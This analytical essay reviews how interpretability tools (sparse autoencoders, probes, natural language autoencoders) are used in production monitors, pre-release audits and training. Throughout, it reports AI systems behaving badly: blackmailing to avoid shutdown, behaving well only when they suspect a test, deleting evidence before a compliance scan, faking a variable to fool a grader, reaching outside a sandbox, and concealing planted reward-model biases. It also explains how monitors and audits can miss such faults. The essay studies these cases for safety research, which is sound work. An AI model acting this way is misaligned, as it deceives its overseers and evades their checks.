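Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. It also did not want to train the detector on customers' real personal data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the filter the two companies built, which uses an SAE.

The filter runs a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the model that answers the customer, and uses the smaller model's activations from layer 12. An SAE turns each token's activation into 32,768 latents. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then labels the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. This takes more compute than a probe on the main model, because every message has to go through a second language model.

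Goodfire trained the detector on text written by language models. The SAE version reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.) The detector was about 10 times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini as a judge and 500 times cheaper than using Claude Opus 4.1, at comparable accuracy.

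Those figures are good evidence for using activations, but little evidence for using an SAE. A probe on Llama's raw activations would also avoid the weak answers that came from prompting, and Goodfire notes that it would bring the same savings. The relevant evidence for the SAE is that its probe found more of the personal data in real Rakuten messages than either ordinary probes or attention probes did.

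This result surprised the researchers because it contradicted most earlier work. They suggest that the gap between the artificial training text and real messages may have been unusually wide. Their dictionary was also smaller relative to the model than most, which may have reduced feature splitting. The large amount of Japanese text may also have contributed, since Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support Japanese. In a separate test on artificial data, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes in Japanese and in mixed text but not in English alone.

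A simpler alternative, fine-tuning the considerably smaller language model DeBERTa for the same task, did at least as well. The fine-tuned model matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and it did better when finding half of an item was enough. Goodfire argues that with probes, Rakuten could add more detectors to the same side model at almost no extra cost and without disturbing the existing ones. That is a reasonable argument for a company that expects to need dozens of filters, but the fine-tuned model looks like the better choice for personal data alone.

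Rakuten deployed the SAE probes anyway, and Goodfire calls this the first known use of SAEs in a company's safeguards for a language model. Rakuten and Goodfire wrote the account themselves, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. The published accuracy figures come from tests the companies ran to choose a method, so they don't measure how the filter has performed since deployment.

### Smaller monitors

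An SAE may make a monitor smaller even if it doesn't make the monitor more accurate. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, studied monitors that label the topic of each token as a model writes. A phone company could use one to detect when its billing assistant moves from refunds to tax advice.

The study used Gemma 3 1B and 4B and seven business topics, including healthcare, law and customer service. The training data were 10,000 artificial conversations, with each part labeled by topic. For every token, the monitor received 150 latents from each of the model's last ten layers, or 1,500 numbers, compared with 25,600 in the raw activations from the same layers of the 4B model.

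The researchers trained three kinds of small neural network on SAE latents and on raw activations. On the 4B model, average F1 over the seven topics was 95.0–96.4% with latents chosen by how well they separated the topics, and 94.9–97.5% with raw activations. The SAE was therefore unnecessary for accuracy, but it allowed smaller monitors. Those that used a fixed set of latents had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for those that used raw activations.

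The saving is smaller once the SAE's parameters are counted. Computing the 1,500 latents takes another 3.84 million parameters on the 4B model, which brings the total to between 5.2 and 7.4 million. Even the largest raw-activation monitor for the 4B model is only about 0.5% of the model's size. The study doesn't compare the latents with other ways of compressing raw activations, which might save as many parameters.

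The monitors kept working when the Gemma models wrote their own answers. With the better ways of choosing latents, they labeled 90–98% of the tokens with a topic that the prompt had asked about. This figure doesn't show whether the label changed at the right word, and the researchers have not run the monitors on a live service.

In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) made SAE monitors much smaller by reducing each to a short logical rule. In one example, a message counts as spam if a latent for special offers is active anywhere in it and a latent for addressing someone personally, which responds to both "your" and "John", is not active on the last token. This rule flags "Get your free prize" but not a message that ends "Thanks, John".

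On 24 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, the rules used an average of 3.8 SAE latents and were right 80.5% of the time. A probe with all 16,384 latents was right 81.7% of the time, and the best probe on raw activations was right 83.8% of the time. The rules had the advantage of being able to use every layer and token, while the probes used only the last token at one layer. When the rules were also limited to the last token at one layer, they trailed the probe with all 16,384 latents by 7.6 percentage points.

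Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of these monitors at once, which slowed the language model by only 2–3%. Simple linear probes with the same access slowed it by 4–5%, so speed is a weak reason to prefer the rules. The rules' main advantage is that an engineer can read them in full, provided the labels on the latents are right. As with the topic monitors, the accuracy figures come from prepared datasets, not live traffic.

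### Which tools run on live services

Three deployments are publicly documented: Google's probes for Gemini, Anthropic's probes for Claude, and Rakuten's filter. Only Rakuten's uses an SAE. Google and Anthropic both had experienced SAE researchers, and both published designs that work on raw activations.

OpenAI has also described monitoring, but apparently not with internal readings. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, summarises how OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what a slower reasoning model should assess. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, which takes significant computing power. Neither description mentions activations, though OpenAI may have probes that it hasn't disclosed.

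All three deployments count as production use but not as decision use. This is because a flag affects what happens to one message or conversation, and none of the companies has reported changing a model's training or release in response to a flag.

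## Internal readings in audits before release

A developer can use much slower tools in an audit than on live traffic, because the tools run on a limited set of test conversations instead of every message. Auditors are also looking for faults in the model itself, not for harmful messages as monitors do.

An audit consists mostly of behavioural tests, in which testers give the model a chance to do harm and record what it does. Such a test reveals little if the model recognises that it is being tested. This problem became hard to ignore with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Anthropic's system card (the report on tests and risks published with a release) describes about 52,000 runs of scenarios in which the model could, for example, blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Earlier Claude models consistently acted unethically in such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive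 actions only twice, but it was also much more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test.

Discarding every transcript that mentions a test and scoring the rest doesn't work if the model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore examined the model's activations before release, in what it believed was the first such audit of a leading model.

### Comparing training snapshots

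The auditors trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of one snapshot, a copy of the model saved during post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed about the same on other snapshots. Otherwise, a latent might appear to become more active only because the SAE fit one snapshot better than another.

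They then ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same texts, averaged each latent's activation over all tokens, and ranked the latents by how much the average had risen. On a set of honeypots (artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave), the latent for "fake or suspicious content" rose most, and "machine-generated text" came ninth. On the blackmail scenarios, "machine-generated text" rose most, followed by a latent for AI safety and the Rationalist movement, an online community that often discusses AI safety.

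For the honeypots, the auditors recorded latents only on the prompt, so the model's own remarks about a test could not have caused the increases. The auditors still had to judge which of the ranked changes mattered, because other latents in the same top ten concerned word fragments, polite requests and JavaScript.

Some latents became less active, including one for mystical, often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took this as a hint that the model's behaviour had really improved. The auditors found no latents for deception or secrecy among the changes, though Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't rule out deception.

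A second method compared the models' outputs instead of their activations. It exaggerates whatever training changed, by replacing the final model's logits with

final + *α*(final − earlier)

If a token has a logit of 1.0 in the earlier model and 1.5 in the final one, *α* = 1 raises it to 2.0. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and sooner, including in a scenario where the final model had not mentioned one. The tendency was therefore present in the final model's probabilities even when its answer didn't mention a test.

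### Suppressing the idea of a test

A latent can become more active without affecting what the model does, so the auditors next steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent awareness of a test, applying the edit at every token. Ten directions came from SAE latents and four from pairs of prompts. For one of those four, the auditors took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario." They adjusted the strength by hand because weak steering had little effect and strong steering made the model write nonsense.

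If Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it took the scenarios for tests, suppressing that idea should make it behave worse. The results differed between three sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, no edit | Misaligned, no edit | Misaligned, highest rate after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

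In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has leaked a company's techniques to students and can delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete it, without mentioning a test. When the auditors suppressed the model's internal direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it deleted the files. Unstated awareness of a test may have contributed to the original refusal. But the edited model deleted the files without any written reasoning about them, so the edit may just have made it worse at thinking the situation through.

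As a control, the auditors suppressed ten random SAE latents at the same strength on the honeypots. Mentions of a test fell by less, and the model took no misaligned actions. This makes it unlikely that the strength of the suppression alone explains the original effect.

The experiment's 8–9% figure is the highest for any of the 14 directions, and most of the others gave 0% or 1–5%. With 100 honeypots, chance alone could produce much of that difference. If every direction had a true rate of 4% and the results were independent, at least one of the 14 would reach 8% about half the time. Some commentators therefore read too much into the experiment when they describe it as replacing a false score of 0% with a true one of about 8%.

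The directions may also represent more than awareness of a test. If one of them mixed "this is a test" with "behave ethically", suppressing it would weaken both, and the model would misbehave for a reason unrelated to tests. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the latents refer to good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out.

The auditors also tried the edits in longer conversations, in which another AI model set up each scenario. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mining operation whose waste was poisoning villages downstream. The unedited model called this a test and refused to take part. With "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, the model kept maximising production after reading that 47 patients had arrived at a clinic with acute poisoning. In most of the added misbehaviour, as here, the model went along with harmful instructions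 or a leading scenario instead of pursuing a goal of its own.

To see whether the latents mattered without any edits, the auditors collected 1,000 honeypot responses from the early snapshot, because the final model mentioned tests too often to leave enough responses that didn't. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Awareness of a test therefore explains at most a small part of why some responses were worse than others.

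### How much a reassuring result should count

Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was no more misaligned than older Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, but not all of it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also says the results do not indicate a secretly misaligned model.

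Anthropic released the model, recommended that such audits become a standard part of safety testing, and called for more realistic tests. The reading is unusually well documented, but Anthropic didn't name any release decision that would have been different without it, so the case doesn't meet the test for decision use.

A defender of these audits can reply that finding no fault also informs the release decision. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model has a serious hidden fault. Its audit would catch 60% of such faults and raise a false alarm on 10% of sound models. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 2.3%. If the company releases models only when that chance is below 3%, it would release this one because of the audit, even though the planned date never changed.

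The reply is right, but it depends on how often the audit catches real faults. If it caught 10% of them instead of 60%, the same clean result would leave the risk at 5%. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is fairly reliable here because it rests on what the edited model did, while the absence of a deception latent is evidence only if the SAE had one to find. Outsiders also can't check a company's private threshold, so reassurance alone is not enough.

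### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can plant a fault in a model to estimate how often an audit catches one. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a Claude model to pursue a hidden objective and set up a game in which the goal was to find it. The United Nations University (UNU) describes both blind investigations by people and automated methods.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version of this model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (models that score answers during training). These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal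 why. An investigator who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found a symptom, but to succeed must also find out that the model has learned that these habits exploit errors in the reward model.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents with access to an SAE. The agents succeeded only when the SAE's training data included the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mostly as a complicated way to search the training data, which a developer already has and can search directly. Faults are harder to find when the model has combined information from many places, so that no single document describes them.

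This experiment is weaker evidence for SAEs than a simple success rate would suggest. It also explains why Anthropic's researchers wanted a tool that could describe an activation without a fixed dictionary.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the activation reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.

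Both models train to lower the same reconstruction error as an SAE, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², with *h* scaled to length one. The reconstructor can learn from this error directly. The verbalizer has to choose between separate words, which leaves no gradient to follow, so it learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In the open versions, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

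This signal doesn't reward text for being true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without preparation, the text did become garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructions then captured 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. To check for a code, the researchers shuffled the paragraphs, paraphrased them or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

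Editing the NLA's text can also test whether the model uses what the text describes. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the NLA's text. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random direction had less effect. The edit therefore seems to have changed something that influenced the answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

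### NLAs in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a new set of agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, look for the planted objective. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the original game. The agents could talk to the altered model and, depending on the experiment, use an SAE, an NLA or a search of the training data. Neither the SAE nor the NLA had been trained on the invented documents.

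Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent first got the model to put chocolate in a recipe. It then read the text the NLA produced for that response, which described the habit as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The SAE didn't reliably improve results in any version of the experiment.

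The NLA had one advantage in the comparison because its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model. Its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented study, while the SAE had to build its dictionary from ordinary text. A company auditing its own model could use the same advantage, so this weakens the result as evidence about SAEs more than as evidence for NLAs.

Other details make the success look more fragile. Output from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. When agents could search only the first-stage training text, they usually looked up "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA distracted them.

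Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether an agent had won. The researchers had added a rule giving more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules gave too little. They adjusted the judge to agree with two of them on 22 reports before using it on the full set. The procedure is reasonable, but the researchers who developed the tool also set the standard for success.

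### Invented details and other limits

NLAs often make verifiably false claims about a text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad claims about the subject were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Researchers therefore read the output for themes and pay little attention to single details.

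These checks apply only to claims about the text. If an NLA reports that a model suspects a trick, there is no passage to compare the report with. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer something from an activation that the original model never worked out. An SAE or a linear probe does simple arithmetic on the activation, so it is less likely to add such inferences. An NLA could also miss information, because some may be in a form that neither model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers for bad behaviour as a possible case.

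The researchers tested whether NLAs detect unstated evaluation awareness by comparing Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts from evaluations with transcripts from ordinary use. For each transcript, they took the activations of 50 random tokens from the model's responses and flagged the transcript if at least one NLA description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, they flagged two of 50 ordinary transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

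As expected, the rate rose when researchers steered the model towards awareness of a test and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it. The absolute rate means little, however, because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would therefore flag about 5% of transcripts in which the model was unaware of the test. The method can also undercount. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than awareness appeared in the model's written responses, since 50 tokens cover only a small part of a long response.

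The compute required limits how much of a model's behaviour an NLA can cover. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens to explain each activation, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. This is practical for an auditor with a few suspicious transcripts. Checking every token of a model's training this way is infeasible, though the researchers think SAEs or linear probes might work for that.

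### From Haiku 4.5 to Mythos 5.2

The system cards after Sonnet 4.5 contain more internal evidence, but it is still only loosely connected to release decisions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic left out the full results of its blackmail tests and two similar sets of tests. In a passage of the card quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the model often stated that it was in a test and probably had "high unverbalized awareness" the rest of the time. This was a clear decision about what to report, but the evidence Anthropic gave for it was what the model wrote, from which it inferred the unverbalized awareness.

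Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 extends the method to deception by omission. After the model left out worrying information about Anthropic or worrying instructions it had received in some tests, the company monitored its feature activations. Internal readings are useful here because a reader can't tell from the answer alone what the model left out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February, after an audit in which NLAs helped explain a fault. The auditors had given the model a calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. It might have been deliberately deceptive, or it might have worked out the sum itself and ignored the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's output mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at earlier tokens.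 A graph of the influences between SAE features supported the second explanation by showing that the model had computed its own answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool.

The reading replaced an alarming explanation with a more ordinary one, which may well have reassured the people responsible for the release. NLAs also helped trace the model's sudden switches into other languages to faulty training data, but that helped repair the training rather than inform a decision about release.

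Auditors had a more formal role with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable model to date. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the model's system card, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before staff could use the model in agentic tools. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security pursued about 12 lines of investigation. They found no coherent misaligned goals, and internal use went ahead. Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour only later, while monitoring that use.

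This is the clearest public example of interpretability staff taking part in a review that could have blocked a model. The review didn't block it, so this doesn't count as decision use. The case also shows that a clean result after one day may mean little, because the worst behaviour had not yet been found. Anthropic plans to repeat and improve the process.

Other tools searched the model's training transcripts. *Section 4b*, from the same outside summary, describes an automated system that used SAE features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) and evaluation awareness. It flagged transcripts with activations in the top 1% and grouped them for further filtering. *White-Box Interpretability* describes one flagged case in which a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing activated as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.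 Some transcripts will always fall in the top 1%, even if all of them are harmless, so a flag is a reason to read a transcript rather than a finding about the model.

An NLA also turned up a case of apparent cheating in Mythos Preview's training. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's text described this as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone who reads the program can see that the variable's value is wrong, which makes the explanation more believable than it would be from the NLA's text alone.

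Claude Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April. An outside commentator on its card reports that suppressing the model's awareness of tests raised deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any earlier Claude model. The commentator also reports that Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but still released the model, and acknowledged in the card that some questions remained unanswered. This account is second-hand, and the difference between models may partly reflect the strength of the edits. Anthropic adjusted that strength by hand when it tested Sonnet 4.5, and a stronger edit can produce a larger effect even if two models rely on awareness equally.

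If the account is right, Anthropic released the model despite a reading that counted against it, and without a full explanation of that reading. This case is therefore more revealing than those in which the readings were reassuring. Anthropic may have weighed the result against better evidence from other tests, but the account mentions no decision that the reading changed.

Behavioural evidence changed Anthropic's overall risk rating later in the year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, kept the rating at "low". The higher rating did not prevent either release, but the cards explicitly link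 the evidence to a changed judgement, and such links are rarer for internal readings.

Anthropic's *Announcements* dates the next release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to 9 November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

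But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The drop from 21% to 3.1% could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. The same was true of Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect scores a year earlier. Anthropic admits that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. It combines evidence from interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external tests, so a reader can't tell how much the interpretability research contributed to the release.

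### Anthropic sets a goal and retires it

Anthropic turned some of this practice into a public plan in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing catastrophic risks that took effect in February. For models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research, Anthropic planned systematic alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". The policy also introduced a separate list of goals that the company would grade in public but did not regard as hard commitments.

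As of May, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* included a goal of incorporating findings from interpretability research into the company's alignment assessments by 1 October 2026. Under the same goal, Anthropic would test its methods on intentionally misaligned models and publish the findings in system cards or separate risk reports.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported mixed progress on the goal. It said interpretability had become "an important part" of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards contained interpretability evidence, which should include the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as well as the models above. The company had also used misaligned models to test its arguments, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It then retired the goal while it considered which goals would do most for alignment.

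Anthropic says it did what it had promised on reporting interpretability evidence, so the retirement doesn't look like a move away from the method. The shortfall was in the tests on misaligned models, which matter more than additional findings would because they are the best available way to estimate how often an audit would catch a real fault. Without that estimate, nobody can judge how reassuring a clean result is.

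The goal was also modest, because it required Anthropic to include and publish findings but set no result that would delay or change a release. In its October update, Anthropic promised further thinking on alignment goals, but the only minimum commitment it retained from this goal was to keep the public version of Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, in line with the version used in training.

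### OpenAI and Google

Nearly all the detailed public evidence on audits of this kind comes from Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the tools to examine a new model's internals before release, but neither appears to have published an audit as detailed as the one for Sonnet 4.5. Private audits may exist.

In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. This was a more dramatic release decision than any in the Claude cards. Testers could have established the failure by observing the model's behaviour, without reading its activations, though internal readings may have helped explain it.

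## Internal readings in training

Developers can also use internal readings to change a model during training. A reading may help them find faulty training data, choose training examples, or create new ones. It can also be part of the loss or reward, where it affects the model's updates without anyone looking at it. The more directly training depends on a reading, the more it matters whether the model could learn to defeat it.

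### The Claude that answered English in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one example from Anthropic's system card, the model answered in Russian when a distressed user wrote at 3 a.m. that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

The auditors found signs of Russian before the word "vodka", the obvious candidate for what made the model answer in Russian. They used a tool that turns activations into text, apparently an early NLA. On the word "next", its output described the text as opening with Russian. On "sitting", it described broken English, "likely translated from Russian". NLAs often invent details, so it matters that an SAE latent that promotes the words "Russia" and "Moscow" also became active on "next". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues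 replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

They then searched the NLA's output for names of languages in five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the output mentioned the language well before the model first used it. It hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the tool wasn't bringing up languages at random.

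The researchers suspected a mistake in the supervised fine-tuning data, the example conversations that a model is trained to imitate. They thought someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. To predict the language of such an answer, a model would have to detect small traces of translation in the English prompt. The researchers later found training data like this.

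Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), credits NLAs with helping to find the data "that caused this". The paper's evidence is slightly weaker, because it shows only that the data matched the hypothesis. Retraining the model without those examples would directly test whether they caused the switching. Neither account reports such a test or says what Anthropic did with the data.

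Anthropic very likely removed or corrected the examples, since it had no reason to keep them. The system card attributes the switching to earlier versions of the model, which is consistent with a fix, but unwanted behaviour can also fade without one. For example, another early snapshot of Opus 4.6 sometimes invented instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published experiment on Claude. The final model did this much less often, although Anthropic applied no fix aimed at it.

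It is also unclear how much the reading added. If a model answers English prompts in Russian, that is already a good reason to search its training data for English prompts with Russian answers, which an ordinary language-detection program could do without access to activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a tool that only answers questions would probably have missed the early signs of Russian, because nobody would have known what to ask. That is a good argument for NLAs over such tools, but it doesn't rule out a simple data search.

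The case therefore comes close to decision use but does not pass the test. There is good documentation of the internal reading but not of the repair, and Anthropic could plausibly have found the data without the reading.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to study a mathematics problem on which Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, but kept writing 48. Before using the NLAs, they already suspected that this happened because the model had memorised problems with wrong answers.

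### Broken training exercises

Anthropic also monitored SAE latents during reinforcement learning. Latents associated with being tested were active for genuine reasons in about one transcript in 1,000. They pointed to a few kinds of exercise, including one that required the model to use a database nobody had set up and another that asked it to prove a false theorem.

Exercises like these are worth repairing whether or not the model suspects a test, because it may learn to bluff when a task is impossible. Engineers got a short list of transcripts to read from the latents. But the model usually wrote down its suspicion, so a text search would have found many of the same exercises. Anthropic presents the exercises as ones that provoked suspicion and doesn't say it repaired them as a result.

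### Qwen-Scope and examples for inactive latents

Alibaba's Qwen team wanted to use SAEs throughout a model's development. *Qwen-Scope*, released in May 2026, covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Six are base models and one is tuned to follow instructions. The release includes 544 SAEs, two for each layer of each model.

Sparse autoencoders can be used to sort data. To build a detector for toxic text, researchers measured how often each latent was active in toxic and clean texts, then kept the latents with the largest difference. For example, a latent that is active in 70% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones scores 0.65. The detector flags a text if any of the chosen latents is active on any token.

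This simple rule reached an F1 above 0.90 in English. Latents chosen with English examples also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. With a tenth of the labelled data, the detector reached about 99% of its full performance. But the team mostly compared the detector with other versions of itself, so these results don't show that it is better than a linear probe trained on the same texts.

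A second use is to find gaps in the data that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Suppose an SAE has latents for poison, forged documents and stalking, but only the first two activate on the existing examples. The team would then have a language model use the stalking latent's description to write a request, a disguised version of it and a suitable answer. They kept an example only if it activated the intended latent.

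The new examples activated 99.74% of the target latents. That is impressive for a small dataset, but partly true by design, because the team had discarded examples that missed their target. What matters is whether the data improved the model. To test this, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus different sets of safety examples:

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
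|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new without target latents | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new for target latents | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The third row is a good control because it shows that adding synthetic examples alone was not enough. With target latents, 8,000 examples did almost as well as 120,000 existing ones.

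The accuracy figure is the average of the share of harmful requests that failed and the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The improvement came from the harmless requests. Compared with the 8,000 existing examples, the targeted data made the model refuse far fewer of them, but slightly more harmful requests succeeded.

### Choosing 100 examples out of thousands

A developer can also use latents to select from data that already exist. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, published in November, tried to pick the 100 most useful examples from large collections of instructions. They gave each latent the score

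importance = mean value × length of its direction ÷ entropy

Here entropy measures how unpredictable an active latent's strength is. If two latents have directions of length one and the same mean value of 2, but entropies of 1 and 4, their scores are 2 and 0.5. Latents that activate often, strongly and steadily score higher.

Swift and Psounis kept the top four latents and added a fifth at random for variety. They chose the examples on which these five were most active at the last token. The latents came from Gemma 3 12B, but they used the selected examples to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, so one set of readings can help choose data for several models.

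The results were mixed. When Qwen3 8B was trained on the SAE-selected examples, a judge model preferred its answers to a reference 13.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% for 100 random examples and 12.2% for the full dataset. Two selection methods that don't use SAEs did better, with 15.6% and 14.8%. The full dataset gave the best results on a separate set of standard benchmarks.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE method had the best combined score, more than three times that of one rival. But its win rate was only 0.95%, compared with 0.28% for the rival. On the 300-question test, that is a difference of about two answers. The same four latents also ranked highest in both datasets, so the method may detect something common to most instruction data rather than what is valuable in a particular set.

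### Producing bad answers on purpose

The Qwen team found another use for latents in reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. This training can't do much about a failure that rarely appears in any group. If a model gets stuck repeating itself in one answer out of 1,000, and each group has eight answers, only about one group in 125 would include that failure.

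To find latents for repetition, the team compared activations on the first and last occurrence of the same token in repetitive answers. Using the same token reduces the chance of finding a latent for a particular word. The team then added the latents' directions to the model's activations while it generated one answer in each group. The reward function scored this answer along with the normal ones, so training regularly included an example of the behavior to avoid.

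Repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested (1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters). The effects on other abilities were mixed. The largest model's score on mathematics problems in several languages rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary training. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on following instructions fell from 71.0% to 69.0%.

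The team had first tried to steer the model towards good answers. This didn't work well, because steering couldn't supply the reasoning a correct answer needs and could make the text less fluent. Clumsy text matters much less in an answer the model is supposed to avoid.

### OpenAI's misalignment latents

OpenAI has used latents to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area also misbehaves on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced this effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on narrow sets of bad answers, such as incorrect health advice.

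The researchers used an SAE to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. One of the latents that became more active represented what they called a toxic persona. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down made a misaligned one behave better. This suggests that the bad advice had strengthened a general tendency to play such a character.

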